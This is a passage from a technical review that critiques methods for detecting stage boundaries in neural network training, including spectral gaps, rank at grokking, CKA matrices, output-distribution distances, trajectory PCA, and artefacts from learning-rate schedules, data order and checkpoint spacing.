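| The same two, no weight decay | 6 | 0 | 1.1 times |

One false alarm in 24 controls overstates how well the gap separates grokking runs from controls. Only six controls had the same weight decay as the grokking runs, and the false alarm was among those six. The other 18 had different weight decay, so they cannot show whether the gap responds to generalisation or to weight decay. With one false alarm in six runs, the 95 per cent interval for the false-alarm rate is from below 1 to 64 per cent.

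Xu's accounts of that control also conflict. The table lists it among the operations that never generalise, with the decline at step 41,700. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a longer companion study with the same range of declines, describes the exception as a run that grokked late on $x^2 + y^2$, an operation that does generalise, in which case it would not be a false alarm. The two papers also give different windows, 20 updates and 10.

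The gap is ambiguous because it is zero in two opposite cases. When the updates in a window have equal length, the gap is zero if they are all parallel, since only $g_1$ is above zero, and also if they are all at right angles, since the eigenvalues are all equal. The gap also scales with the square of the update length, so if every update became 6.3 times shorter with no change in direction, the gap would shrink by a factor of about 40. A ratio such as $g_2/g_3$ would not change under this rescaling.

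Weight decay probably contributes to the decline. In the *Lifecycle* study, Xu split each update into the parts due to the gradient and to weight decay. On Dyck, the gradient's share of the movement along the leading direction fell from 98 per cent before grokking to 5 per cent at grokking. On SCAN, where the task is to turn commands into actions, it fell from 89 per cent to 0.2 per cent. This shift cannot occur in controls without weight decay.

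The companion study also covers Dyck and SCAN. The gap shrank by a factor of 4.5 to 50 in all six runs that grokked, but it shrank in the controls too. Xu separates the two groups by the gap's more gradual decline in the controls, but gives no rule for how sharp a decline must be. In the tables, Xu measures each decline up to the grokking step, which is unknown during a run. For a related measure, how much of the whole training path lies along one direction, Xu did use a null, a random walk with steps of the same length. Beating this null rules out aimless wandering, but any steady drift would also beat it.

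The evidence from language models is more limited. Xu found a correlation of about 0.66 in absolute value between the ratio at the largest gap and the validation loss, both in a 51-million-parameter model trained on short stories and in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In the smaller model, the two matched best when the loss led the ratio by about five window positions, so the loss curve gave earlier notice. In GPT-2, the position of the largest gap shifted at step 17,800, when the training text changed.

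Xu wrote all these studies alone, and no one else appears to have published a replication of the gap decline. The closest test is in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), which tracked the ratio between the second and third values over windows of 20 updates in a two-layer network. Across 15 seeds, the ratio levelled off at a high value only in the condition that grokked. This supports the idea that the update spectrum differs when a network groks. However, the ratio levelled off after grokking, so it could confirm the transition but not predict it.

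### Rank at the grokking step

If a network moves from a lookup table to a compact rule, the rank of its weights should fall. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Khanh (2026) tested whether the rank measured at the grokking step reliably indicates the complexity of the solution.

The main experiment trained a two-layer MLP, without attention, on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Khanh held the weight norm at a fixed multiple $\rho$ of its usual value at grokking, used up to nine values of $\rho$ with six seeds each, and trained for 200,000 steps. Khanh measured the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which maps each input number to a vector. Khanh dated grokking to the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90 per cent, and counted compression as complete once the rank had fallen 90 per cent of the way from its value at grokking to its final floor.

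At every value of $\rho$ where the network fully generalised, the rank at grokking was well above the floor, typically 3 to 5 times as high. In the runs that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7. The rank at grokking also didn't show whether the embedding would later compress. At $\rho = 1.00$, the rank was 46 at grokking and 42 at the end, because the network never fully generalised and its embedding never compressed. At $\rho = 1.05$, the rank was 48 at grokking and 12 at the end.

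Compression finished a median of 18,000 steps after grokking for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as grokking had taken. Khanh presents this as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who reported that low-rank solutions appear when validation loss drops.

The length of the lag depends on the tolerance. Khanh found a lag of 0.65 times the grokking time at a tolerance of 20 per cent of the drop, about 1.0 times at the default of 10 per cent, and 1.46 times at 5 per cent. If the rank approached its floor exponentially after grokking and the default gave 1.0, the 20 and 5 per cent tolerances would give 0.70 and 1.30. These values are close enough to Khanh's that the compression may be a gradual relaxation, with no distinct moment at which it happens. Khanh's safer claim, that the lag is at least 10,000 steps, does not depend on the tolerance.

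The overstatement also occurs when the norm is not held fixed. With ordinary weight decay, the median rank fell after grokking from 37 to 18 for addition, from 35 to 18 for multiplication and from 23 to 3 for parity. Participation ratio and stable rank showed a smaller effect on addition. In a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, the rank at grokking was only about 1.3 times the floor, and the lag was about 27,000 steps. That network was erratic, and only 16 of its 21 fixed-norm runs reached 90 per cent test accuracy.

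To find what controls the lag, Khanh measured how much of the compression was over by the grokking step:

$$\text{share finished} = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The share of the total fall in rank that had occurred by grokking was 0.66 for the MLP and 0.87 for a transformer without LayerNorm. Adding only LayerNorm to that transformer reduced the share to 0.25. If the transformer's rank started at 60 and ended at 10, it would be about 16 at grokking without LayerNorm and about 48 with it. Khanh hypothesized that LayerNorm has this effect because it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and specified a test in advance. A transformer that rescaled only the embedding inputs had a share of 0.90, so the hypothesis failed the test.

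These shares also qualify the claim that compression lags generalisation. In two of the three networks, most of the fall in rank came before grokking, and only the end of the fall lagged. A changepoint detector might well place its boundary on the steep early part of the fall.

The floor can be unreliable too. In MLP runs with weak weight decay, the rank stayed near 22 after grokking, but much later the norm doubled and the rank dropped to about 4. Such a run would look converged before the drop if the plateau were taken as the floor. The LayerNorm comparison used few seeds and 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the exact values. The preprint has a single author, who also led the study of the fixed norm, and nobody has independently replicated it.

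### One transition, several dates

Different statistics of the same matrix can give different times for the same change. Suppose a matrix starts with four singular values of 5. From step 0, three of them shrink smoothly by a factor of $e$ every 1,000 steps, as they would under a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001 if the weights received no gradient, while the fourth stays at 5. The norm falls from 10 to 5, and every rank measure falls from 4 to 1.

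| Statistic | Step at which half of its fall is over |
|---|---|
| Stable rank | 350 |
| Total weight norm | 440 |
| Participation ratio | 720 |
| Effective rank | 1,000 |
| Effective rank, unsquared | 2,000 |

The dates differ by a factor of almost six, although there is only one change and it is gradual throughout. Measures that give more weight to small singular values reach their halfway point later. The date also depends on the threshold. Using 90 per cent of the fall instead of half moves the date for the effective rank to about step 2,000.

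Real runs show the same spread. In Golwala's eight runs, grokking came at step 5,100 on average. The norm flag came 450 steps after grokking, while the signal from a measure of how well the network's internal representations separate the classes came 950 steps before it. Khanh cites a measure of the circular features behind modular addition that reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. Xu's commutator defect also rose before grokking on modular arithmetic. These figures come from different networks and thresholds, so only Golwala's two can be compared directly.

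The sharpest disagreement is over when spectral entropy, the logarithm of the effective rank, falls relative to generalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), from the same group as the fixed-norm study, reports that entropy collapses before generalisation, based partly on a control with matched norms. Khanh's audit finds that the rank of the embedding finishes falling long after generalisation. Both can be true if the first collapse occurs in the network's internal representations and the second in its embedding weights, or if one study dates the start of a fall and the other its end. Logging both statistics in the same runs and dating their falls by the same rule would settle the disagreement.

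## Comparing checkpoints by their representations and outputs

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so a change in a weight statistic does not show that the network treats its inputs differently. A more direct approach is to feed the same inputs to every checkpoint and compare their internal representations or final outputs.

### The similarity matrix

A layer's representation of an input is the list of its neurons' activations. Running $m$ inputs through a checkpoint gives a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Comparing these matrices for every pair of checkpoints gives a square grid of similarity scores, with training time along both axes. If the representation is stable for a while, changes quickly and then settles again, the high scores form two square blocks along the diagonal. Each block is read as a stage, and the corner where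 two blocks meet as a stage boundary.

The usual score is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the representation matrices of two checkpoints, after subtracting the mean of each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which record how alike each pair of inputs is, give the same number, so CKA depends only on whether the same inputs are alike at both checkpoints. *POUR* (2025), a study of how to make networks forget data, proves that rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, and that slightly unequal stretching changes it only slightly. A falling weight norm that merely rescales a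 layer's activations therefore creates no boundary.

As an example, take four inputs: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. One neuron has activation $+a$ for red and $-a$ for blue, and another has $+b$ for squares and $-b$ for circles. Between checkpoints with strengths $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{a^2a'^2 + b^2b'^2}{\sqrt{a^4+b^4}\,\sqrt{a'^4+b'^4}}.$$

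| Checkpoint $(a, b)$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3, 0) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 (3, 1) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 (1, 3) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 (0, 3) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1 |

The matrix has two blocks, with a boundary between checkpoints 2 and 3, where the layer switches from mostly colour to mostly shape.

Some studies compute only one row of this matrix. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), for example, compares each fine-tuning checkpoint with the pre-trained model. Such a comparison shows how much the network has changed since the start of fine-tuning but not whether it is still changing. A checkpoint with equal strengths would have a CKA of 0.71 with both checkpoint 1 and checkpoint 4, although those two have nothing in common.

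### Three phases in image classifiers

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, computed full matrices for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They trained most networks for 4,000 epochs with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001, so a learning-rate schedule cannot have caused the blocks in those runs. In some runs, 20 per cent of the images had wrong labels.

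They describe three phases. The network first learns general features, then memorises mislabelled or unusual examples, and finally continues to change while fitting the training set almost perfectly. The third phase starts at the first epoch with a training error below 0.001, which does not depend on CKA. They use the CKA matrices to place the boundary between the first two phases by hand, near the steepest fall in the error on mislabelled or unusual examples. Any match between the blocks and this boundary is therefore partly a result of how they chose it.

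Even so, the blocks in the matrices matched the phases only in some layers. In ResNet-18 trained with Adam, these layers included the first convolutional layer and the output of the fourth block. In the transformer, they were encoder blocks 4 to 12, which changed together. The matrix blocks were also clearer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam. A boundary found in one layer's matrix may therefore not appear in another layer's, or in the same network trained with another optimiser.

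The plotting scale also affects what looks like a block. Sharon and Dar plot epochs on a logarithmic axis. Suppose the pair $(a^2, b^2)$ in the two-neuron example rotated at constant speed from all colour to all shape over 4,000 epochs. The CKA between epochs 1 and 400 would still be 0.99, and those epochs would fill 72 per cent of the axis, so a steady drift would look like one long early stage.

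Comparing every pair of checkpoints can reveal a return to an earlier state that comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would miss. Late in training with Adam, the first layer of ResNet-18 resembled its random initial state more than its state at the epochs with low test error. The effect disappeared when Sharon and Dar raised a constant in Adam's update rule enough to switch off its rescaling of gradients.

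### Checkpoints of language models

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a similar matrix to choose checkpoints of three language models with about a billion parameters each. The matrix contains cosine similarities between middle-layer activations instead of CKA scores, and the paper compares it with accuracy on a grammar test. In Pythia, the activations changed sharply between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, while accuracy rose from about 50 to over 90 per cent. That interval covers a thirtyfold increase in training text and overlaps the window in which Olsson's group saw induction heads form, so the change in activations need not be due to grammar. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

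A late block of similar checkpoints may also mean only that the weights have almost stopped changing. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared the published checkpoints of a 16-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI. The structure of the model's embeddings differed between checkpoints while the learning rate was high and converged as the rate decayed to zero.

Blocks in a CKA matrix can be groups of similar layers rather than training stages. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares a model's layers with one another at a single checkpoint and finds that such blocks become clearer later in training.

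### What CKA misses

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In the example, checkpoint 1 has no information about shape and checkpoint 2 has enough to separate squares from circles perfectly, yet their CKA is 0.99. If the task were to name the shape, the network would have gone from chance to perfect accuracy within a single block.

Sharon and Dar found a similar gap with a second measure. They trained a linear classifier on a layer's activations at each epoch, and measured the similarity of two epochs as the share of points on which their classifiers agreed. The points came from 500 planes through the space of images, with 2,500 points on each plane. For the first layer of ResNet-18, this share varied more than CKA did, so the layer's usefulness for the task changed more than its CKA scores suggested. The second measure also showed that the return towards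 the random state was temporary. However, training the classifiers adds some randomness to this measure.

CKA can also fall when little of importance has changed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that stretching the distances between inputs can lower CKA even if the order of the distances stays the same, so that every input keeps the same nearest neighbours. For example, if three inputs lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3 and the last one moves to 10, the order of the three distances does not change, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.94. This is a bigger drop than the loss of all shape information caused.

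The score also depends on the number and choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. With too few inputs, the score is biased upwards. For two unrelated random representations with $p$ neurons and $m$ inputs, it is about $p/(p+m)$, so a layer of 3,000 neurons would score 0.75 with 1,000 inputs and 0.23 with 10,000. A matrix built from a few hundred sentences could therefore show high similarity between checkpoints even if the representations had changed completely. A change in how a model processes computer code may also not appear in the matrix if all the inputs are news articles.

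### Counting jumps in class separability

With a similarity matrix, the reader has to find the blocks. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) instead applies a fixed threshold to class separability, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that lies between classes rather than within them. Computing it requires labelled data. The paper counts a transition whenever separability in any of four network blocks changes between measurements by more than 5 per cent of its value at epoch zero.

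The experiment covered 75 fine-tuning runs of 50 epochs each, using ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers and taking measurements every five epochs. Runs with more transitions had lower test accuracy on the two standard CIFAR datasets, but the relationship was much weaker on a harder dataset and on corrupted images.

| Dataset | Runs | Correlation of accuracy with transition count | With network depth | With transition count, after controlling for architecture |
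|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | −0.93 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.86 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | −0.45 | −0.87 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | 15 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 |

When the three architectures are treated as separate categories (last column), none of the correlations is statistically significant. The strong correlations on CIFAR therefore come mostly from differences between architectures. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5 per cent accuracy, and the 101-layer network averaged 8.7 transitions and 74.0 per cent. Jithendrakumar reports a significant correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100 after controlling for depth as a numeric variable, but that analysis assumes that depth has a linear effect and is based on 15 runs.

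The count is also a poor measure of sudden change. A run has only about ten intervals between measurements, so 8.7 transitions means the deepest network crossed the threshold in almost every one. Steady growth can produce such a count. If separability rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.20 over 50 epochs, each interval adds 10 per cent of the starting value and counts as a transition. The same steady rise from 0.30 to 0.40 produces no transitions.

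Jithendrakumar did not test other thresholds but argues that the threshold matters little because the rank correlations are similar. That argument fails because a different threshold could order the runs differently. The study has a single author and has not been independently replicated.

### Distinguishing outputs before and after a step

Another approach compares only the model's outputs, so it needs no access to its layers. It comes from physics, where researchers look for the temperature or other setting at which a material changes state. Arnold and Schäfer (2022), in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, analyse a method called learning by confusion. One picks a trial value of the setting, labels all samples below it "left" and all samples above it "right", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Repeating this for each trial value gives an accuracy curve,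 which should peak at a real boundary because the labels there match a real difference. Perfect accuracy at either end of the range does not indicate a boundary, because every sample there has the same label. Arnold and Schäfer derived the best possible accuracy directly from the probabilities of the samples, so no classifier needs to be trained.

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to text and use the training step as the setting. For each point between two checkpoints, they average the output distributions of the $L$ checkpoints before it and of the $L$ checkpoints after it. Their preferred measure of the difference between the two averages, $P_{\text{left}}$ and $P_{\text{right}}$, is equivalent to

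$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{\big(P_{\text{left}}(x) - P_{\text{right}}(x)\big)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x) + P_{\text{right}}(x)},$$

where $x$ ranges over possible outputs. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. A language model gives the probability of any text, so a sample of generated texts is enough to estimate $D$. A local peak marks a candidate boundary.

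The choice of $L$ matters. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question is 0.9 before a training step.

| What happens at that step | Peak $D$, $L = 1$ | Peak $D$, $L = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| The probability falls to 0.1 and stays there | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| It falls to 0.1 at one checkpoint, then returns to 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

$D$ can peak without a sudden change. If the log odds of "yes" rise at a constant rate throughout training, $D$ still peaks where the probability reaches one half, because the probability changes fastest there. Arnold and Schäfer likewise note that a peak alone cannot distinguish a phase transition from a crossover.

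Arnold and colleagues first tested the method on finished models. When the prompt asked whether a number was larger than 42, $D$ peaked at 42 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model and was flat for several models without instruction tuning. When the prompt was just a number, $D$ had a peak between 2020 and 2021 for all the Pythia models, probably because Pythia encodes numbers below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 on as two. The method finds real changes in output but does not distinguish a skill from an effect of tokenization.

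To study training, Arnold and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, 20 prompts from web pages and seven very short prompts such as "I" and "?". With $L = 6$, both sets of prompts gave a peak at the start of training and another near step 80,000. With $L = 1$, the short prompts gave peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. In each case, a single checkpoint differed sharply from its neighbours, and the output then returned almost to what it had been. They conclude that these peaks do not mark transitions between phases.

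The peak near step 80,000 at $L = 6$ is the best candidate for a lasting change, although averaging only reduces the effect of an outlier. Arnold and colleagues also applied the same measure to histograms of the weights. Individual layers changed quickly near steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000, but it is unknown whether these changes caused the outliers. Some peaks moved when the prompt changed, so the choice of prompts affects which boundaries appear, much as the choice of inputs does for CKA.

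### Word statistics in a small transformer

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) also look for boundaries in generated text, but summarise it with statistics chosen in advance. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds, and sampled 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. A word counted as correct if it appeared in the training text.

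The loss fell smoothly, but the average length of correct words rose in an S-shaped curve from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of distinct incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply. Hong and Hong also cut the text into 21-word windows, counted the correct words in each and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. The ratio of variance to mean fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. This ratio and a second measure of distance from the Poisson distribution both changed sharply around steps 230 to 250, and Hong and Hong treat the agreement as evidence of a real reorganisation.

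The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because a Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline for a window of fixed length. If each word is correct independently with probability $p$, the number of correct words in a window follows a binomial distribution, whose ratio of variance to mean is $1-p$. The ratio for incorrect words is $p$. As the model improves and $p$ rises from near 0 to near 1, the first ratio falls from 1 towards 0 and the second rises from 0 towards 1, even if words remain independently correct. The distance from the Poisson distribution changes for the same reason. Both measures therefore mostly reflect the share of correct words.

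The share of exactly correct answers can rise steeply while the underlying skill improves gradually. If a model gets each character of a three-letter word right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it gets the whole word right 12.5 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.8, it does so 51 per cent of the time.

The timing of the transition is also imprecise. Hong and Hong place the sharp change at steps 230 to 250, but describe the model at step 300 as still approaching the transition, and the number of distinct correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400. The samples show that the model moved from fragments to words during this period, but they don't show that the change was abrupt.

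### Principal components of the training trajectory

Principal component analysis, which Olsson's group applied to per-token losses, also works on the parameters. A plot of the training trajectory along the first two components may have a bend that looks like the start of a new stage. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), two components accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variation in the paths of several image classifiers. The paths also bent sharply where the experimenters cut the learning rate.

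Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that neither a low-dimensional path nor a smooth bend requires any learning. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost at right angles. The inner product of the positions at times $s$ and $t$ is then close to the smaller of $s$ and $t$ (for steps of unit length), whatever the random steps happened to be. Principal components depend only on these inner products, so every such walk gives nearly the same picture. The share of the variance along component $k$ and the position along it at step $t$ of $n$ are

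$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}, \qquad x_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

The first component accounts for 61 per cent of the variance and the second for 15 per cent. Plotting one against the other gives a smooth arch that turns halfway through the walk. Higher components also turn at regular intervals. Component three, for example, turns one third and two thirds of the way through. None of these turns marks an event, and they all move if the record ends earlier. The arch in the earlier example of ten tokens learned at a constant rate has a similar shape.

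They then compared this result with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. The components of its training trajectory resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift in one direction. The drift lowers the loss, so this resemblance does not mean that training is random. But the first component mostly captures the drift, and the others can look like those of an ordinary random walk, so bends in these plots are not evidence of stages.

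The share of variance should be compared with the same baseline. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) reports that one direction dominates the path of each block in a small transformer. It uses displacements from the starting weights without subtracting their mean, on the grounds that subtraction removes the steady drift. Subtraction does not remove a straight drift, since the centred positions still lie on the same line. However, leaving the mean in changes the first component's share for a pure random walk to $8/\pi^2$, or 81 per cent, so only a share well above that would indicate a more directed path.

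Researchers who still use principal component analysis accept the random-walk objection and add comparisons that a random walk cannot reproduce. Carroll and colleagues cite the random-walk result and warn that principal components of time series must be interpreted with care. In their study of regression transformers, they analysed the networks' outputs on 512 fixed sequences instead of the weights. They fitted one set of components to all the runs, which differed in $M$, the number of regression problems in the training data. They then plotted two known solutions that they had left out of the fit, ridge regression and averaging over the memorised problems, and the second component roughly separated them.

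Runs with few problems went straight to the memorising solution. At intermediate $M$, the detour through ridge regression appeared as a bend in the path. The bend grew stronger with $M$ and coincided with a dip in the loss on new problems. A random walk would not produce bends that change systematically with $M$ and pass near a solution computed from a formula. However, the two components explained only 27.5 per cent of the variance, and the first appeared to track general progress through training.

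This defence requires the solutions in advance, which a skill-agnostic detector does not have. Without them, the natural null model is a random walk with the same pattern of step sizes as the real run. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein built such a walk for a linear model whose steps shrank exponentially, and the walk's path looked very similar to the model's.

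## False boundaries from schedules, data order and checkpoint spacing

A detected boundary may come from the training recipe or the analysis rather than from what the network learned. Cutting the learning rate or changing the mix of training text can cause a real change in the loss or the weights at that step. In other cases, training continues as before, and the boundary comes from the checkpoint spacing, the time axis or a threshold. Repeating the run with new random seeds won't reveal either problem if every run uses the same schedule and checkpoint steps.

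### Learning-rate schedules

Most large runs raise the learning rate to its peak during a warmup and later decay it. Sharpness changes with the learning rate. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with a warmup, a constant learning rate and then a decay. The preconditioned sharpness fell during the warmup, stayed at the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose during the decay. A detector run on this curve would probably place one boundary where the warmup ends and another where the decay begins.

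A learning rate cut can create a false boundary because it raises the stability limit on sharpness. Under plain gradient descent, cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 200 to 2,000, so sharpness can rise even if the network learns nothing new.

The same problem affects OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Kalra and colleagues found that its critical sharpness fell quickly early in training and then rose for the rest of the run. The learning rate warmed up for 2,000 steps, then followed a cosine curve designed to reach a tenth of its peak at 5 trillion tokens. Pretraining stopped at 4 trillion, when the rate was about 19 per cent of its peak, so the stability limit was more than five times its value at the peak rate. The model then trained on a further 50 billion tokens from a new data mix while the rate fell linearly to zero. A boundary at the start of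 this phase could come from the data or the rate, and one run is not enough to tell which.

A rate cut can also make the loss drop. Take a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$ and add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each gradient. The weight never settles at the minimum but jitters around it, which keeps the average loss above the minimum by

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta a)}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, this excess is 0.105 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.010 at a rate of 0.01. Half of the drop happens within about 35 steps of the cut. The weight is still jittering around the same minimum, although the drop looks like a sudden improvement on a loss curve.

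A constant learning rate can make learning seem to slow. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), which describes pretraining a large model on Huawei's chips, reports that each segment of the loss curve matched one stage of the recipe. The loss fell more slowly in the second stage, which the paper attributes to the constant learning rate, but benchmark scores kept improving. A plateau rule might therefore mark a pause in learning that the benchmarks don't show.

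### Changes in the training data

Many training recipes change the data partway through. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model trained in three phases, in which the share of code rose from 23 to 42 to 59 per cent. The loss shifted visibly where the mix changed. The learning rate was constant across the first change, so it cannot explain that shift. At the second change, around step 274,000, the learning rate also started to decay.

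The task also changed between phases. Some documents had their middle section moved to the end, so the model had to fill the gap using the text on both sides. This was done to 50 per cent of documents in the first phase, 10 per cent in the second, and 50 per cent of code documents but no others in the third. The training losses before and after a phase change therefore measure performance on different tasks. Measuring the loss on fixed held-out text would remove this effect.

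The order of the data also produced 16 small dips in the loss within each phase. The pipeline sorted the training sequences by a hash, which put exact duplicates next to one another at roughly the same place in each of the phase's 16 shards. At the full batch size, the dips would come about every 11,500 steps in the first phase, 5,200 in the second and 3,100 in the third. A detector could mistake the shorter interval for a new regime. Kojic and colleagues found no measurable effect on training and left the duplicates in place.

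Training on the same data for several epochs produces a more regular pattern. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024) describes a training loss that drops sharply at the start of each epoch and then gradually rises. The loss on a batch falls when the network trains on it and slowly rises while the network trains on others, but the fall appears in the loss curve only when the batch returns in the next epoch.

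How recently the network last saw each example explains much of the sawtooth in the loss. If the data are reshuffled every epoch, an example at the start of an epoch was last seen 0.5 epochs earlier on average, and an example at the end was last seen 1.5 epochs earlier. The average gap falls from 1.5 epochs to 0.5 at every epoch boundary, and the loss drops with it. Without reshuffling, the gap is always one epoch, and when batches are drawn with replacement, it does not depend on the position in the epoch. This fits the paper's finding that the sawtooth is weak without shuffling and absent with replacement.

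A switch to unfamiliar data usually makes the loss jump. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss spiked sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning, then fell below its starting level. Higher learning rates made the spike larger but gave a lower final loss, so the size of the jump is a poor guide to what the network eventually learned. The spike was smaller when the fine-tuning data included some of the original training text.

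Sorting examples into a curriculum has a similar effect. Across 84 small language models, *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) found large spikes in training loss but no significant tendency for less stable runs to improve less on benchmarks. One of the best models had more severe spikes than several worse ones.

The choice of vocabulary can make a boundary easier to see. Hoogland and colleagues used only 5,000 tokens, about a tenth of GPT-2's vocabulary, and suspect that this made the plateau after the bigram stage more prominent. With a larger vocabulary, each token pair is rarer.

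### Loss spikes and restarts

Spikes also occur without a change to the recipe. *K2-V2* reports that most of its spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training, though a severe one appeared near step 464,000. The published loss curve omits the stretches of training that restarts discarded, so a detector would give different results on that curve than on the raw log.

A constant-level changepoint detector can report two boundaries for a short spike, one on each side. Masking spikes before the search can prevent this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers open language models with up to 375 billion parameters, gives a usable rule for identifying spikes. A spike starts when a score measuring how far the loss is from its usual range rises above 5, and ends when the score has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps.

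Training systems may also change the run in response to a spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes software that, during the training of a 300-billion-parameter model, skipped the affected update, put the data back into later batches at random and lowered the learning rate if the spike persisted. The actual learning rate can then differ from the planned schedule, so checking for schedule artefacts requires the logged rate.

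A spike often depends on both the data and the state of the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) links many spikes to documents containing long repeated sequences. The same sequence could cause a spike in one data order but not after reshuffling, or in a large model but not a smaller one. Some batches containing it caused no spike. Masking the repeated text removed many, but not all, of the spikes in gradient size.

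### Checkpoint spacing

Suppose a run has consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, and a metric is low at the first and high at the second. The metric changed at some point in those 488 steps, but the checkpoints don't show exactly when or whether the change was sudden. One study might report the last checkpoint before the change and another the first checkpoint after it, so their estimates for the same run could differ by a factor of almost two.

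The published Pythia models have checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps. This switch from doubling to even spacing can make a smooth curve appear to have a boundary. The table samples the power law $2 + 8t^{-1/3}$, the earlier example of a curve with no transition, at this spacing.

| Interval between checkpoints | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|
| 128 to 256 | 0.327 |
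| 256 to 512 | 0.260 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.165 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 0.080 |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | 0.051 |

Each fall between checkpoints is about four fifths of the previous one until step 2,000, where the fall halves. A rule based on the change per checkpoint may report a boundary there. Dividing each fall by the number of steps, or by the change in $\log t$, avoids this false boundary.

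Hoogland and colleagues saved 100 checkpoints of their regression transformer at even intervals over 500,000 steps and 90 at logarithmic intervals. If the logarithmic series starts at step 1, the checkpoints near the first stage boundary, at step 1,000, are about 150 steps apart. Near the last boundary, at step 320,000, they are up to 5,000 steps apart.

The logging code can also change the measurement. Halfway through training, Kojic and colleagues moved their model from 32 machines to 16 while keeping the effective batch size fixed. The load-balancing loss, which measures how evenly the model spreads tokens among its specialised subnetworks, dropped noticeably even though the model's behaviour had not changed. The software compares each small piece of a batch with a running average that it resets at every step. With fewer machines, each one processed more pieces per step, so the average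 came closer to its true value before the reset.

### Linear and logarithmic time

Many plots of training use a logarithmic time axis, which can turn a steady approach to a limit into an apparent transition. Consider a skill score that follows

$$f(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}.$$

Its slope, $e^{-t/\tau}/\tau$, is greatest at step 0 and shrinks from then on, so the curve has no inflection and improvement never speeds up. Against $\log t$, however, the slope is

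$$\frac{df}{d\log t} = t\,\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{t}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

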